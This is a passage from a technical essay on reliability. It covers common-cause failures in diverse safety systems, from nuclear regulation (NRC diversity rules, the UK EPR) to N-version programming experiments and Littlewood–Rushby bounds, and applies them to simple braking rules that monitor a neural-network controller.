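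The plant owners had planned to power the backup's logic from the trip system's batteries, but the NRC refused. It allowed shared isolators, partly because an extra isolator would add failures of its own. The regulation extends the diversity requirement further for the second scram system at the other manufacturers' plants, all the way to the interruption of power to the rods.

The staff changed their mind about letting the backup share sensors with the trip system. Their July 1983 draft had called shared sensors unacceptable, because one electrical fault in a shared sensor could disable both the backup and a channel of the trip system. Even then, they did not ask for sensors of a different type. They argued that trip systems already measure a variety of quantities with a variety of sensors, so all of them failing from a common cause was sufficiently unlikely. That argument is reasonable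 for a reactor, but it does not apply to a braking rule that relies on one distance reading from one laser.

The phrase "sensor output" soon led to a dispute. Owners of boiling water reactors had installed the same type of Rosemount trip unit in the trip system and in the backup. A trip unit compares a sensor's reading with a limit and sends the trip signal, so it is in effect the tripwire. The owners argued that it counted as part of the sensor and was therefore exempt. They added that the two systems differed in other ways, such as whether a circuit had to gain or lose power to cause a trip.

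Miraglia's memorandum rejects both arguments. General Electric, which designed these reactors, had treated the sensor and the trip unit as separate components. Rosemount had also recently reported that a manufacturing change could make the units fail to act under certain conditions, the kind of fault identical units would share. The NRC's *Implementation of Alternate Rod Injection System (ARI) Diversity Requirements* (1991) confirms that the agency's executive director upheld the staff. If the owners had won, both systems could have used the same comparison circuit despite the rule requiring a diverse backup.

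The regulation has changed little since. The text in force on 5 August 2026 was last amended in 2007.

### Branch Technical Position 7-19

When the 1984 rule was written, engineers worried mostly about parts like Salem's breakers. In *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, Preckshot writes that engineers could usually attribute common failures in older analogue systems to slow processes such as corrosion or premature wear. Careful inspection may find these. Software does not wear out, but identical copies share any fault from the first day.

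The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) tells the agency's reviewers how to judge digital systems with this problem. It is guidance, so applicants may propose other ways of meeting the regulations. The ninth revision, from May 2024, rests on four points of Commission policy:

1. The applicant must assess the whole plant's defence in depth and diversity, in proportion to how much the digital system matters to risk.
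2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure, using realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach, or both.
3. The assessment must show that each such failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or is not significant to risk. Otherwise the applicant must provide a diverse means of protection.
4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, independent and diverse from the digital system, unless the applicant proposes something equally safe.

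Second, the NRC's realistic method does not need a reliable failure probability, so nobody has to multiply two small numbers or choose a beta. The applicant takes each accident in the plant's safety analysis, assumes that the digital system has failed at the same time, and works out whether the rest of the plant keeps the consequences within limits. For the motorway car, the developer would assume that the network and every component that shares its faults have failed, then work out what else would stop the car.

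Applicants can also argue that diversity inside the digital system eliminates a particular common failure. For this argument, the NRC requires independence as well as diversity, because diverse parts can still share equipment.

Reviewers therefore check that each diverse part can perform the safety function by itself, without relying on common components. The parts may share power supplies, memory, data buses or communications modules only if the failure of a shared item could not defeat the safety function or put the plant in a condition that nobody could reasonably mitigate. Each part must also work in the plant conditions in which it would be needed, and the operator must keep testing it.

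The same criterion covers engineering and maintenance tools whose failure could affect both parts. These tools are easy to overlook because they may be absent during an accident, like the faulty instrument that miscalibrated both of the car's sensors in the earlier example.

The NRC has no formula for deciding whether a backup is different enough from the main system. Its contractors developed a method for scoring a design's diversity, but nobody had benchmarked it, and the guidance warns against using a score as the only justification. An applicant doesn't have to show diversity if the system is very simple and has been tested exhaustively.

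### What counts as a backup

A diverse backup may perform the same function as the system it backs up or a different one. It need not be safety-grade equipment, provided that it is good enough to work when needed. Applicants may count a plant's ordinary control systems as the backup. If such a system is in continuous use, it needs no extra quality standards, presumably because operators would soon notice if it stopped working. If it is normally on standby, applicants must show that it will work reliably. Most tripwires are like standby systems, since months may pass between demands on them.

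A person can also be the backup. The applicant must show that operators have enough time and can perform the action reliably, and the manual controls should connect to the circuit downstream of anything the common failure could affect. The 30 seconds at Salem only partly support this policy, because the operators did shut the reactor down but at first disbelieved the indicator showing that they needed to.

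Extra protective equipment can also do harm. The NRC asks applicants to consider common-cause failures that make a system act when it shouldn't or only partly act. If only one division of an emergency cooling system starts while the displays show that everything has started, operators may take longer to understand the problem than if nothing had started.

### When a risk argument can replace the backup

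The third point used to be stricter. The 1993 policy, which Preckshot reproduces, required applicants to provide a diverse means whenever a postulated common failure could disable a safety function. In 2022 the NRC's staff proposed allowing risk arguments as an alternative, and the Commission agreed, with edits, in May 2023. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires a diverse means only if the failure is significant to risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate.

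There are decent reasons for the change. Backups cost money, can trip a plant unnecessarily and add equipment to maintain. A diverse backup for a system that hardly affects the risk of an accident may be a poor use of an engineer's time.

It is hard to know which systems those are. Branch Technical Position 7-19 warns that some plants' risk models leave out details of digital hardware and software, or some of the dependencies between systems. Those details determine whether two systems fail together.

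An applicant could partly avoid the problem by assuming that the common failure will happen and calculating how much the plant's risk rises. If it rises only slightly, the probability of the failure hardly matters. An argument that depends on the failure being rare requires an estimate of how rare, and the evidence for that is no better than it was in 1993. For a rule guarding a neural network, I expect it to be much easier to defend an argument that assumes the failure happens.

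### Britain and the EPR

British regulators have relied more on limiting the reliability that a designer may claim. They have generally resisted claims that a single computer-based system will fail much less often than once in 10,000 demands, however carefully its developers worked. To claim higher reliability, the designer has to add a diverse backup.

The EPR, a large pressurised water reactor from the French companies AREVA and EDF, tested this policy. In April 2009 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then Britain's nuclear regulator, raised a formal objection in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009). For comparison, the safety case for Sizewell B, Britain's newest reactor, claimed 1 failure in 10,000 demands for the computer-based protection system alone, and 1 in 10 million for that system plus a hardware backup. The EPR's designers claimed 1 in a billion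 for two computer-based systems.

The Sizewell claim already assumes a good deal of independence, because the hardware backup must fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 of the demands on which the computer fails. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million even if they were statistically independent, which is still too often to meet the EPR claim. The EPR designers therefore needed at least one system to be more reliable than the usual limit, and almost no common failures between the two.

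The British, French and Finnish regulators also objected to the connections between systems in their November 2009 *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*. According to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* (2009), they found that the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle" because its control and safety systems had many complex interconnections. Energy Daily quoted their reasoning that if a safety system protects against the failure of a control system, "they should not fail together". AREVA replied, according to Nuclear Engineering International, that nobody had questioned the reactor's safety and that it was adapting the design to local standards.

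The Office for Nuclear Regulation, HSE's nuclear agency, lists the adaptations, which include lower reliability claims for the computer-based systems, a new safety system without computers, and safety-grade displays and manual controls. The designers also made network communication one-way, so systems of lower safety class can receive the protection system's data but cannot send it commands over the same link. HSE then closed the issue, World Nuclear News reported in *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*.

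EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the safety report for the British design, describes two diverse reactor trips, on different technical platforms, that protect against frequent faults. Where possible, the main protection system also measures at least two different quantities for a trip, which gives some protection against a misleading sensor. The designers did not have to provide a second trip where they could show that the consequences of a failed trip would be acceptable.

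The report also describes a service unit that technicians use to change the protection system's settings. They do not leave it permanently connected, and the system accepts changes only after someone activates a release key. This modest precaution would not work if someone stole or misused the key, but it prevents a fault in the service unit from altering the limits during normal operation.

A backup without computers shares no software with the main system, which removes one large source of common failures. It would not help if both systems used the same wrong limit. The American guidance would also accept a computer-based backup if the applicant could show that the two systems were unlikely to fail from the same cause. The British solution makes that easier to show but requires building and maintaining older kinds of electronics.

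### Where a learned controller would fit

The NRC's guidance sorts equipment by its importance to safety. A neural network that adjusted a reactor's power would belong at least in the middle category, which includes equipment that can directly change the power level and could start an accident by failing. For this category, the NRC accepts a less rigorous, qualitative argument that common-cause failures are unlikely, based on the system's design features, the quality of its development and its operating experience. Good operating experience can make up for some uncertainty about the other two, but a newly trained network has no operating experience.

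The wiring could put the network in the highest safety classification. If a trip signal can reach the final device only through control equipment, reviewers must check that everything on the path has that classification. Routing the tripwire's command through the network's computer to save a cable would therefore make that computer critical safety equipment, which gives engineers a strong reason to pay for a separate cable.

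American design criteria also require the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the systems that control the nuclear reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. This suits an untrusted controller because the protection has to work without assuming the controller is reliable. But the criterion covers only single malfunctions. A network in charge of both the rods and the coolant pumps could mishandle them at the same time, which might place a demand on the trip system that no analysis of single malfunctions had included.

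## What N-version programming experiments show

Nuclear regulators require diverse backups because they expect differently built systems to fail on different occasions. Software researchers have tested that expectation by having many people write the same program separately and counting how often the programs fail on the same input.

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are statistically independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about 3 times in a million.

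One proposal for N-version programming was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. Engineers also used pairs of programs in working systems. Swedish railways ran two for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, and the Airbus A310 used two for its slats and flaps. The promised gains in reliability depended on programmers making different mistakes when they worked separately.

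### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 Pascal programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program receives up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. For one condition, the program checks whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

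Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They used a different set for each program, because a common set would have filtered out common faults. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked every output against a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates from the individual failure rates that two or more programs should have failed together on 127 inputs if their failures were independent. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

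The excess varied enormously from pair to pair. In the table, programs 1 to 9 come from Virginia and the rest from Irvine.

| Programs (failures per million inputs) | Joint failures expected by chance | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (323) and 20 (936) | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 (2,297) and 20 (936) | 2 | 325 |
| 3 (2,297) and 22 (9,656) | 22 | 52 |
| 6 (1,149) and 22 (9,656) | 11 | 15 |
| 3 (2,297) and 12 (427) | 1 | 1 |

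Program 20 failed on every input that caused program 8 to fail, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Multiplying their individual failure rates would have underestimated how often they failed together by a factor of about 1,000. Programs 3 and 12, however, failed together about as often as expected if their failures were independent. Nobody could have identified this difference between the pairs from the programs' individual failure rates.

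Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer after rounding. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one point was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail.

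### Unlike faults that fail together

Some joint failures came from apparently unrelated faults in quite different parts of the programs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes error masking, one way this can happen.

Suppose a program must answer "yes" if any one of several conditions is true. If it miscalculates one condition, nobody sees the error unless all the others are false. Say the others are all false on 1% of inputs, and two programs each miscalculate their own condition 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Each program then gives a wrong answer on 1 input in 10,000. Both are wrong on

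$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or 1 in a million, a hundred times the product of their failure rates. The inputs that expose one program's error also expose the other's.

Any calculation that takes a maximum or chooses between branches can have this effect. The anti-missile problem has many such steps, and Bishop suggests that it may be something of a worst case for masking, which is a good reason not to treat the tenfold excess as typical.

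Programs with different faults can also fail together for reasons other than masking. In a later NASA experiment, programs had to work out which of an aircraft's motion sensors were faulty and calculate acceleration from the rest. Two programs with different faults failed together many times, probably because both tended to go wrong just as a sensor's status changed, a moment that was hard to handle.

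### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

The critics called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. They conceded that the UCLA researchers may have picked difficult inputs. They also knew of no evidence that testing removes shared faults. Testers may well overlook the same cases as programmers.

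The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment in which six teams each used a different programming language. Only two of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance were identical. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had measured whether those programs failed on the same inputs, and voting depends on this. Their reply was strong because different faults had caused programs to fail together in their own experiment. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs and also found that they did not fail independently.

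The critics also thought the anti-missile problem left less room for diversity because it was smaller, with a 6-page specification compared with UCLA's 64 pages. Knight and Leveson thought UCLA's specification left less room, because it told programmers which algorithms to use.

Mark Joseph, another critic, objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a voting system produces a wrong result only if its programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson answered that giving no result is also a failure, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. Who is right depends on what the machine can safely do without a result. An aircraft's flight controls have to keep working, but the railway around Gothenburg could stop its trains.

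Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for this one problem. They accepted that professional programmers might produce different results, though not necessarily fewer joint failures. Later projects did better with clearer specifications and more testing. Bishop reports that in one of these projects, voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 13, compared with 4 in the NASA experiment. These practices evidently help, but they do not justify multiplying the programs' individual failure rates to estimate how often they will fail together.

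### Why some inputs defeat everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why programs written separately need not fail independently. Their argument holds even if the programmers have no contact with each other and the specification has no flaws.

Competent people might write many different programs for a given job. The difficulty function θ(*x*) is the fraction of all those possible programs that fail on input *x*. An easy input might have a difficulty of 0.0001, and an input on which one program in ten fails has a difficulty of 0.1.

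Now pick two programs at random. Because their authors worked separately, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of this square over all the inputs that the programs will meet:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Here *E* means the average over inputs. The second step uses the definition of variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The first term on the right is the figure that independence predicts, and the variance is the excess over that figure. Variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult.

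Suppose 99% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.0001 and 1% have a difficulty of 0.1. The average program then fails with probability

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001099$$

Squaring this gives about 1.2 in a million. The actual chance that two programs both fail is

$$0.99 \times 0.0001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.0001$$

or 100 in a million, about 83 times the independent figure. Almost all the joint failures fall on the difficult 1%. If programmers eliminated every failure on the easy inputs, the joint failure rate would hardly change.

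Programs that rarely fail can therefore still fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with programs that fail on an average of only 2 inputs in 10,000, where even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. If the failures were independent, a vote among five such programs would reduce the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude. In their model, the reduction is about two orders of magnitude, and getting below 1 failure in a billion takes seventeen programs instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

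The result describes an average over all the pairs of programs that programmers might produce. A particular pair can do better than the average and may never fail together. Knight and Leveson's pairs varied in this way. For an engineer who has already built two programs, the theory is a reason not to assume independence by default, but it doesn't show how often those two will fail together.

### Methods that struggle with different inputs

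The result also assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each program come from a different one, because its authors use a different method. The two methods, A and B, have their own difficulty functions, and the chance of a joint failure becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

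The covariance measures whether the same inputs are difficult for both methods. It is positive if they are, and it can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, let each method find 1% of inputs difficult, but not necessarily the same 1%. Each method's average failure rate stays at 0.001099. The joint failure rate depends on the overlap:

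| Share of A's difficult inputs that are also difficult for B | Joint failures per million | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 83 times |
| 50% | 50 | 41 times |
| 10% | 10 | 8 times |
| 1% | 1.2 | the same |
| None | 0.2 | about one-sixth |

The first row is the Eckhardt–Lee case. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it as the worst that can occur, so using two methods should on average be no worse than using one. But the methods fail independently only if the overlap is as small as chance would make it. Even a 10% overlap leaves eight times as many joint failures as independence would.

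Negative dependence does occur. Bishop describes a reactor-protection experiment where researchers could switch individual faults on and off. One fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while a fault in the corresponding part of another program could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so these faults could never make both programs wrong together. Engineers could try to arrange this, for instance by pairing a component that tends to overestimate a distance with one that tends to underestimate it, but they would have to know which way each one errs.

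### Whether voting is still worth having

Some defenders of N-version programming accepted that failures were dependent but said it was still worthwhile. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary programs and a voter could be more cost-effective than one excellent program, and that this advantage would grow as engineers aimed for higher reliability.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, found that an average voting trio of programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment failed about 19 times less often than an average single program. The improvement would have been roughly 600-fold if the programs had failed independently, but 19-fold is still large, so Hatton was right that voting can be useful even when failures are dependent.

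The evidence gives less support to his claim about higher reliability. To imitate better programming, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs one by one. The advantage of voting fell from a factor of 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to as much as 92. In the NASA data, by contrast, voting helped by a factor of only 2 in the operating conditions where programs failed least, and by 64 in a condition where they failed far more often. Neither experiment was designed to test this claim, but together they don't support assuming that better components will be less dependent.

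Keeping teams apart has drawbacks beyond the cost of their salaries. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Those conversations help catch errors in the requirements, which all the separate teams would otherwise implement.

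### The experiment with coding agents

Commissioning 27 programs was a large undertaking in the 1980s. AI coding agents, which write and test software from written instructions, have made it much easier. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment using the original specification (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They used 23 language models in five agent systems and asked each model to write one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

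More than half of the accepted programs (27) never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on 115 inputs. They did so on 429. That excess is smaller than the one in 1986, but one very bad program distorts the comparison. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, which raised the number of shared failures expected by chance. Without it, the expected number would have been only about 30.

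The separate figures for each language are more striking. At least two Python programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with the 24 expected if failures were independent. Rust and Pascal also had 419 such inputs each, compared with an expected 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

One geometry mistake accounts for much of this. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them, so a program can wrongly reject points that fit. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, and they found an ambiguity about angles. But the circle mistake looks more like an error by the programmers, similar to the students forgetting the 180 degrees.

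Programs often failed on exactly the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or by different agent systems. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, this happened in 81 of 146 pairs with different languages and 87 of 158 pairs with different agent systems. The differences that engineers can most easily list in a safety case, such as supplier and language, were poor evidence here that programs would behave differently. OpenAI's Codex was a partial exception, because none of its 11 accepted programs failed.

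Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and let each trio vote:

| | Single programs | Voting trios |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Largest number of failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. Voting protects against picking the one terrible program, since the other two outvote it. But that program greatly raises the average for single programs, and the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures each.

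Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. The published figures are consistent with about 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. Voting would fail on all of those inputs in any trio that included at least two of these programs, as nearly a third of all trios do.

### Checks instead of complete programs

A tripwire does not recompute everything the controller does. The closest classical test of code like this is a 1990 study by Leveson, Cha and colleagues, *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*. Twenty-four programmers wrote checks for the anti-missile problem, first from the specification alone, and then added more after reading an existing program. The researchers ran the programs with these checks and compared the results with those from voting.

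Programmers differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some wrote checks that could have caught an error but put them in the wrong place, and many checks raised false alarms. In general, checks written from the specification alone were less effective than those checks combined with ones written while looking at the code. Yet the checks also exposed faults that had escaped a vote among 28 programs on a million inputs. Checks can test a program's intermediate calculations, whereas voting compares only the final results.

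Bishop reports that comparing the outputs of different programs found 18 of 27 faults, the same number as more laborious methods. A fault counted as found only if most of the programs were right, so a mistake shared by two of three programs could go unnoticed.

A hard-coded braking rule for a neural network most resembles a check written from the specification. Reading the code helped the 1990 programmers most, but the rule's programmer cannot usefully read the network's code, because the network's behaviour depends on a vast number of learned weights. The programmer's task is easier in one respect, because checking the gap to the car ahead takes only two divisions, while checking an interceptor decision can require much of the same awkward geometry as making it. False alarms are a problem in both cases.

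### What carries over to a rule and a network

The programs in these experiments all had to produce the same answers from the same specification. A braking rule doesn't implement the network's specification, and it can't make a steering mistake because it doesn't steer. The tenfold excess found in 1986, the figures for coding agents, and the finding that half the students' faults involved more than one program are therefore weak evidence of how often a rule and a network will fail together.

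What does carry over is the effect of difficulty. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's 2001 review applies the same question to code that keeps a main program's commands within safe limits: how likely is it to fail in coincidence with the failures it is there to catch? For a driving situation *s*, let *f*(*s*) be the chance that a network trained in a certain way heads for a collision, and *r*(*s*) the chance that the rule then fails to prevent it. If nothing else links the two failures, the chance of a collision is

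$$P(\text{collision}) = E[f]\,E[r] + \mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$$

In the earlier snow example, the product of the averages accounts for 1 of the 50 joint failures per million demands, and the covariance accounts for the other 49.

Because there is only one rule, *r*(*s*) reflects things that vary within the same general situation, such as sensor noise and the exact position of the other car, rather than an average over programmers. If the rule never failed, *r*(*s*) would be zero for every *s* and the covariance would also be zero, which is why engineers care so much about whether a simple rule can be perfect.

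Eckhardt and Lee's conclusion that the excess can't be negative does not apply here, because a trained network and a hand-written rule do not come from the same population. The covariance could be negative if the network failed mainly on unusual-looking vehicles, which a laser measures as easily as any other, and the rule failed mainly on spray from a wet road, which the network had learned to ignore. It would be positive if both tended to fail in fog. A low covariance is more plausible when one component is hand-written and the other is trained than when one program is written in Python and the other in Rust, but it could still be either positive or negative.

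Engineers can look for the overlap directly by training several networks in the same way, finding the situations that most of them mishandle, and testing the rule there rather than on randomly selected demands. To estimate how often a network and the rule would fail together, they would multiply the networks' average failure rate by the rule's failure rate in those situations, giving more weight to situations that more networks mishandle.

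## When a rule is simple enough to be treated as possibly perfect

If a braking rule never failed, nobody would need to know which situations are difficult for both the rule and the network. No engineer can be certain that a rule has no faults, but *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that being fairly confident is enough. The engineer can then multiply the controller's probability of failure on demand (pfd) by the probability that the rule contains any fault, rather than by the rule's own pfd. This is the strongest formal case for tripwires, and it gives a precise meaning to the claim that a rule is too simple to be wrong.

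The idea came from Britain's Sizewell B reactor, where one of the two people who proposed it had helped assess the protection system in the early 1990s. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The hardwired backup did much less, so the same claim about it might have been credible.

### Perfection and reliability

A rule counts as perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates, even if it departs from some detail of its written requirements. Hardware breakdowns don't count against it, because engineers estimate those separately. The probability of imperfection is the chance that the rule contains a fault that could make it fail in its intended use.

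A probability of perfection is different from high reliability. A rule with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of handling 100 demands without failing, but only a 37% chance of handling 10,000 and almost no chance of handling 100,000. A rule with a 1% probability of imperfection has at least a 99% chance of handling any number of demands without failing, because there is a 99% chance that it has no faults.

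A finished rule either has a fault or doesn't, so Littlewood and Rushby define the probability of imperfection over all the programs that developers might have written for the same job using the same methods. It is the chance that a program drawn from that population has a fault. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function similarly described a population of programs.

### Why the two probabilities multiply

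Let *p*_A be the network's pfd and *p*_B the rule's probability of imperfection, and suppose for now that the assessor knows both. On any demand there are four possibilities:

| | Rule perfect | Rule imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Network handles the demand | Safe | Safe |
| Network fails | Safe | Possible accident |

An accident therefore requires the network to fail and the rule to be imperfect:

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{accident} \mid A \text{ fails}, B \text{ imperfect}) \times P(A \text{ fails}, B \text{ imperfect})$$

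An imperfect rule might still work on most demands, but nobody knows how often it would work on the ones the network gets wrong. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect rule fails every time the network does. The first factor becomes 1, leaving

$$P(\text{accident}) \le P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ imperfect}) \times P(B \text{ imperfect})$$

Imperfection is a fixed fact about the rule, the same on a clear day as in a snowstorm. Learning that the rule has a fault somewhere gives no reason to expect the network to fail on this particular demand, so the first factor on the right is just *p*_A. The result is

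$$P(\text{accident}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The same step does not work with two probabilities of failure on demand (pfds), because a failure of the rule would suggest that the demand is difficult for the network too. The worst-case assumption sets an imperfect rule's chance of failure to 1 in every situation. A constant has no covariance with anything, so the covariance term in the formula for a rule and a network is zero.

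This bound can overstate the risk. In the earlier snow example, the rule misses 5% of stationary vehicles in snow, so it is certainly imperfect. The bound therefore includes no safety benefit from the rule and comes out at 1,000 joint failures per million demands, when the true figure is 50.

Most braking rules will have some weakness of this kind, because their sensors do. The logic that turns readings into a braking command could be perfect, but Littlewood and Rushby consider perfection the wrong measure of how well a monitored quantity matches the real event, since the match varies from one demand to the next. The theorem justifies multiplying probabilities for faults in the logic. An engineer still has to estimate how often fog or snow misleads the laser while the network is also performing poorly.

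### Linked doubts

In practice, an assessor has only beliefs about *p*_A and *p*_B, and evidence that makes one look worse may make the other look worse too.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the project's engineers were careful or careless. If they were careful, the network's pfd is 0.0002 and the rule's probability of imperfection is 0.002. If they were careless, both figures are nine times higher. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, whose product is 10 in a million. But the assessor should multiply within each case and then average:

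$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.0002 \times 0.002) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.0018 \times 0.018) = 0.0000164$$

or about 16 in a million. The link is entirely in the assessor's mind, but it still raises the probability that the assessor should give to an accident.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that difficult demands should not link doubts about the network to doubts about the rule. Frequent network failures in snow, for example, are not evidence of a fault in the rule's logic. They think the doubts should be linked only if the two components have something in common, such as a misunderstood safety requirement or a shared mechanism. This seems right if confidence in the rule comes from a proof. If it comes from the same simulator that produced the network's pfd, the assessor has another reason to link the doubts, because a simulator that leaves out wet-road spray could make both components look more reliable than they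 are.

Their remedy is a third number, *C*, for the probability of a shared problem. They assume that if the problem exists, both components fail on every demand. The bound becomes

$$P(\text{accident}) \le C + (1 - C) \times P_A^* \times P_B^*$$

where the starred terms are the assessor's average estimates of the network's pfd and the rule's probability of imperfection, leaving the shared problem aside.

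If the network's pfd is 0.001 and the rule's probability of imperfection is 0.01, their product is 1 in 100,000. If the assessor also has a shared doubt, *C*, of 1 in 10,000, the bound rises to about 11 in 100,000, nearly all of it from *C*. The table gives the bound in failures per million demands, with the network's pfd fixed at 0.001.

| Shared doubt (*C*) | Imperfection 1 in 100 | Imperfection 1 in 1,000 | Imperfection 1 in 10,000 |
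|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 | 101 | 100 |

In the bottom row, making the rule a hundred times less likely to be faulty reduces the bound by less than a tenth.

Littlewood and Rushby thought an assessor could plausibly put the chance of a common fault as low as 1 in 10 million, but in their example they used 1 in 100,000. They based this figure on the limits British assessors place on such claims, so that *C* would also cover any other link between the doubts. They recognised that this caps what anyone can claim for the pair. One response is to distrust claims of extreme reliability. Another is to criticise the method for treating a mere link between two doubts as a fault that disables everything. Both have some merit, but an engineer who wants to claim a chance of failure below 1 in 100,000 needs a better argument about shared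 problems, which further work on the rule will not provide.

### Monitors and spurious trips

For a monitor over a controller that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby replace the controller's pfd with the rate at which it makes dangerous errors:

$$\text{accident rate} \le M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1}$$

Here *F*_A is the controller's error rate, *P*_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss an error, and *M*₁ is the rate of accidents from mechanisms that the two share, such as a sensor. If the controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a fault, the second term is one accident in 10 million hours. A shared sensor that fails dangerously once in a million hours would then cause about ten times as many accidents as everything else.

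They drop *C* here, arguing that a monitor taken directly from the safety case is so unlike the controller that doubts about one should be independent of doubts about the other. This argument is more convincing when different people wrote the safety case and trained the network. If the same engineers chose the rule's limits and the penalties in the network's reward, one misunderstanding could affect both.

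Missed errors are only half the problem. A second probability of imperfection, *P*_B2, covers faults that could cause spurious trips:

$$\text{spurious trip rate} \le M_2 + F_{B2} \times P_{B2}$$

*F*_B2 is how often the monitor would trip needlessly if it had such a fault, and *M*₂ is the contribution from shared mechanisms. A good controller does not reduce this rate, since a monitor can trip needlessly at any moment. A faulty braking rule that checks the gap ten times a second and goes wrong on one check in a million would brake for no reason about once every 28 hours.

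The evidence required therefore depends on how much harm a needless trip would do. A monitor that only turns on a warning light needs much less evidence than one that triggers an automatic emergency stop. Littlewood and Rushby consider a *P*_B1 of 1 in 1,000 low enough to greatly reduce missed errors. If a needless trip is dangerous, *P*_B2 may have to be as low as 1 in a million, unless tests of the monitor show that it would rarely trip needlessly even if it were faulty.

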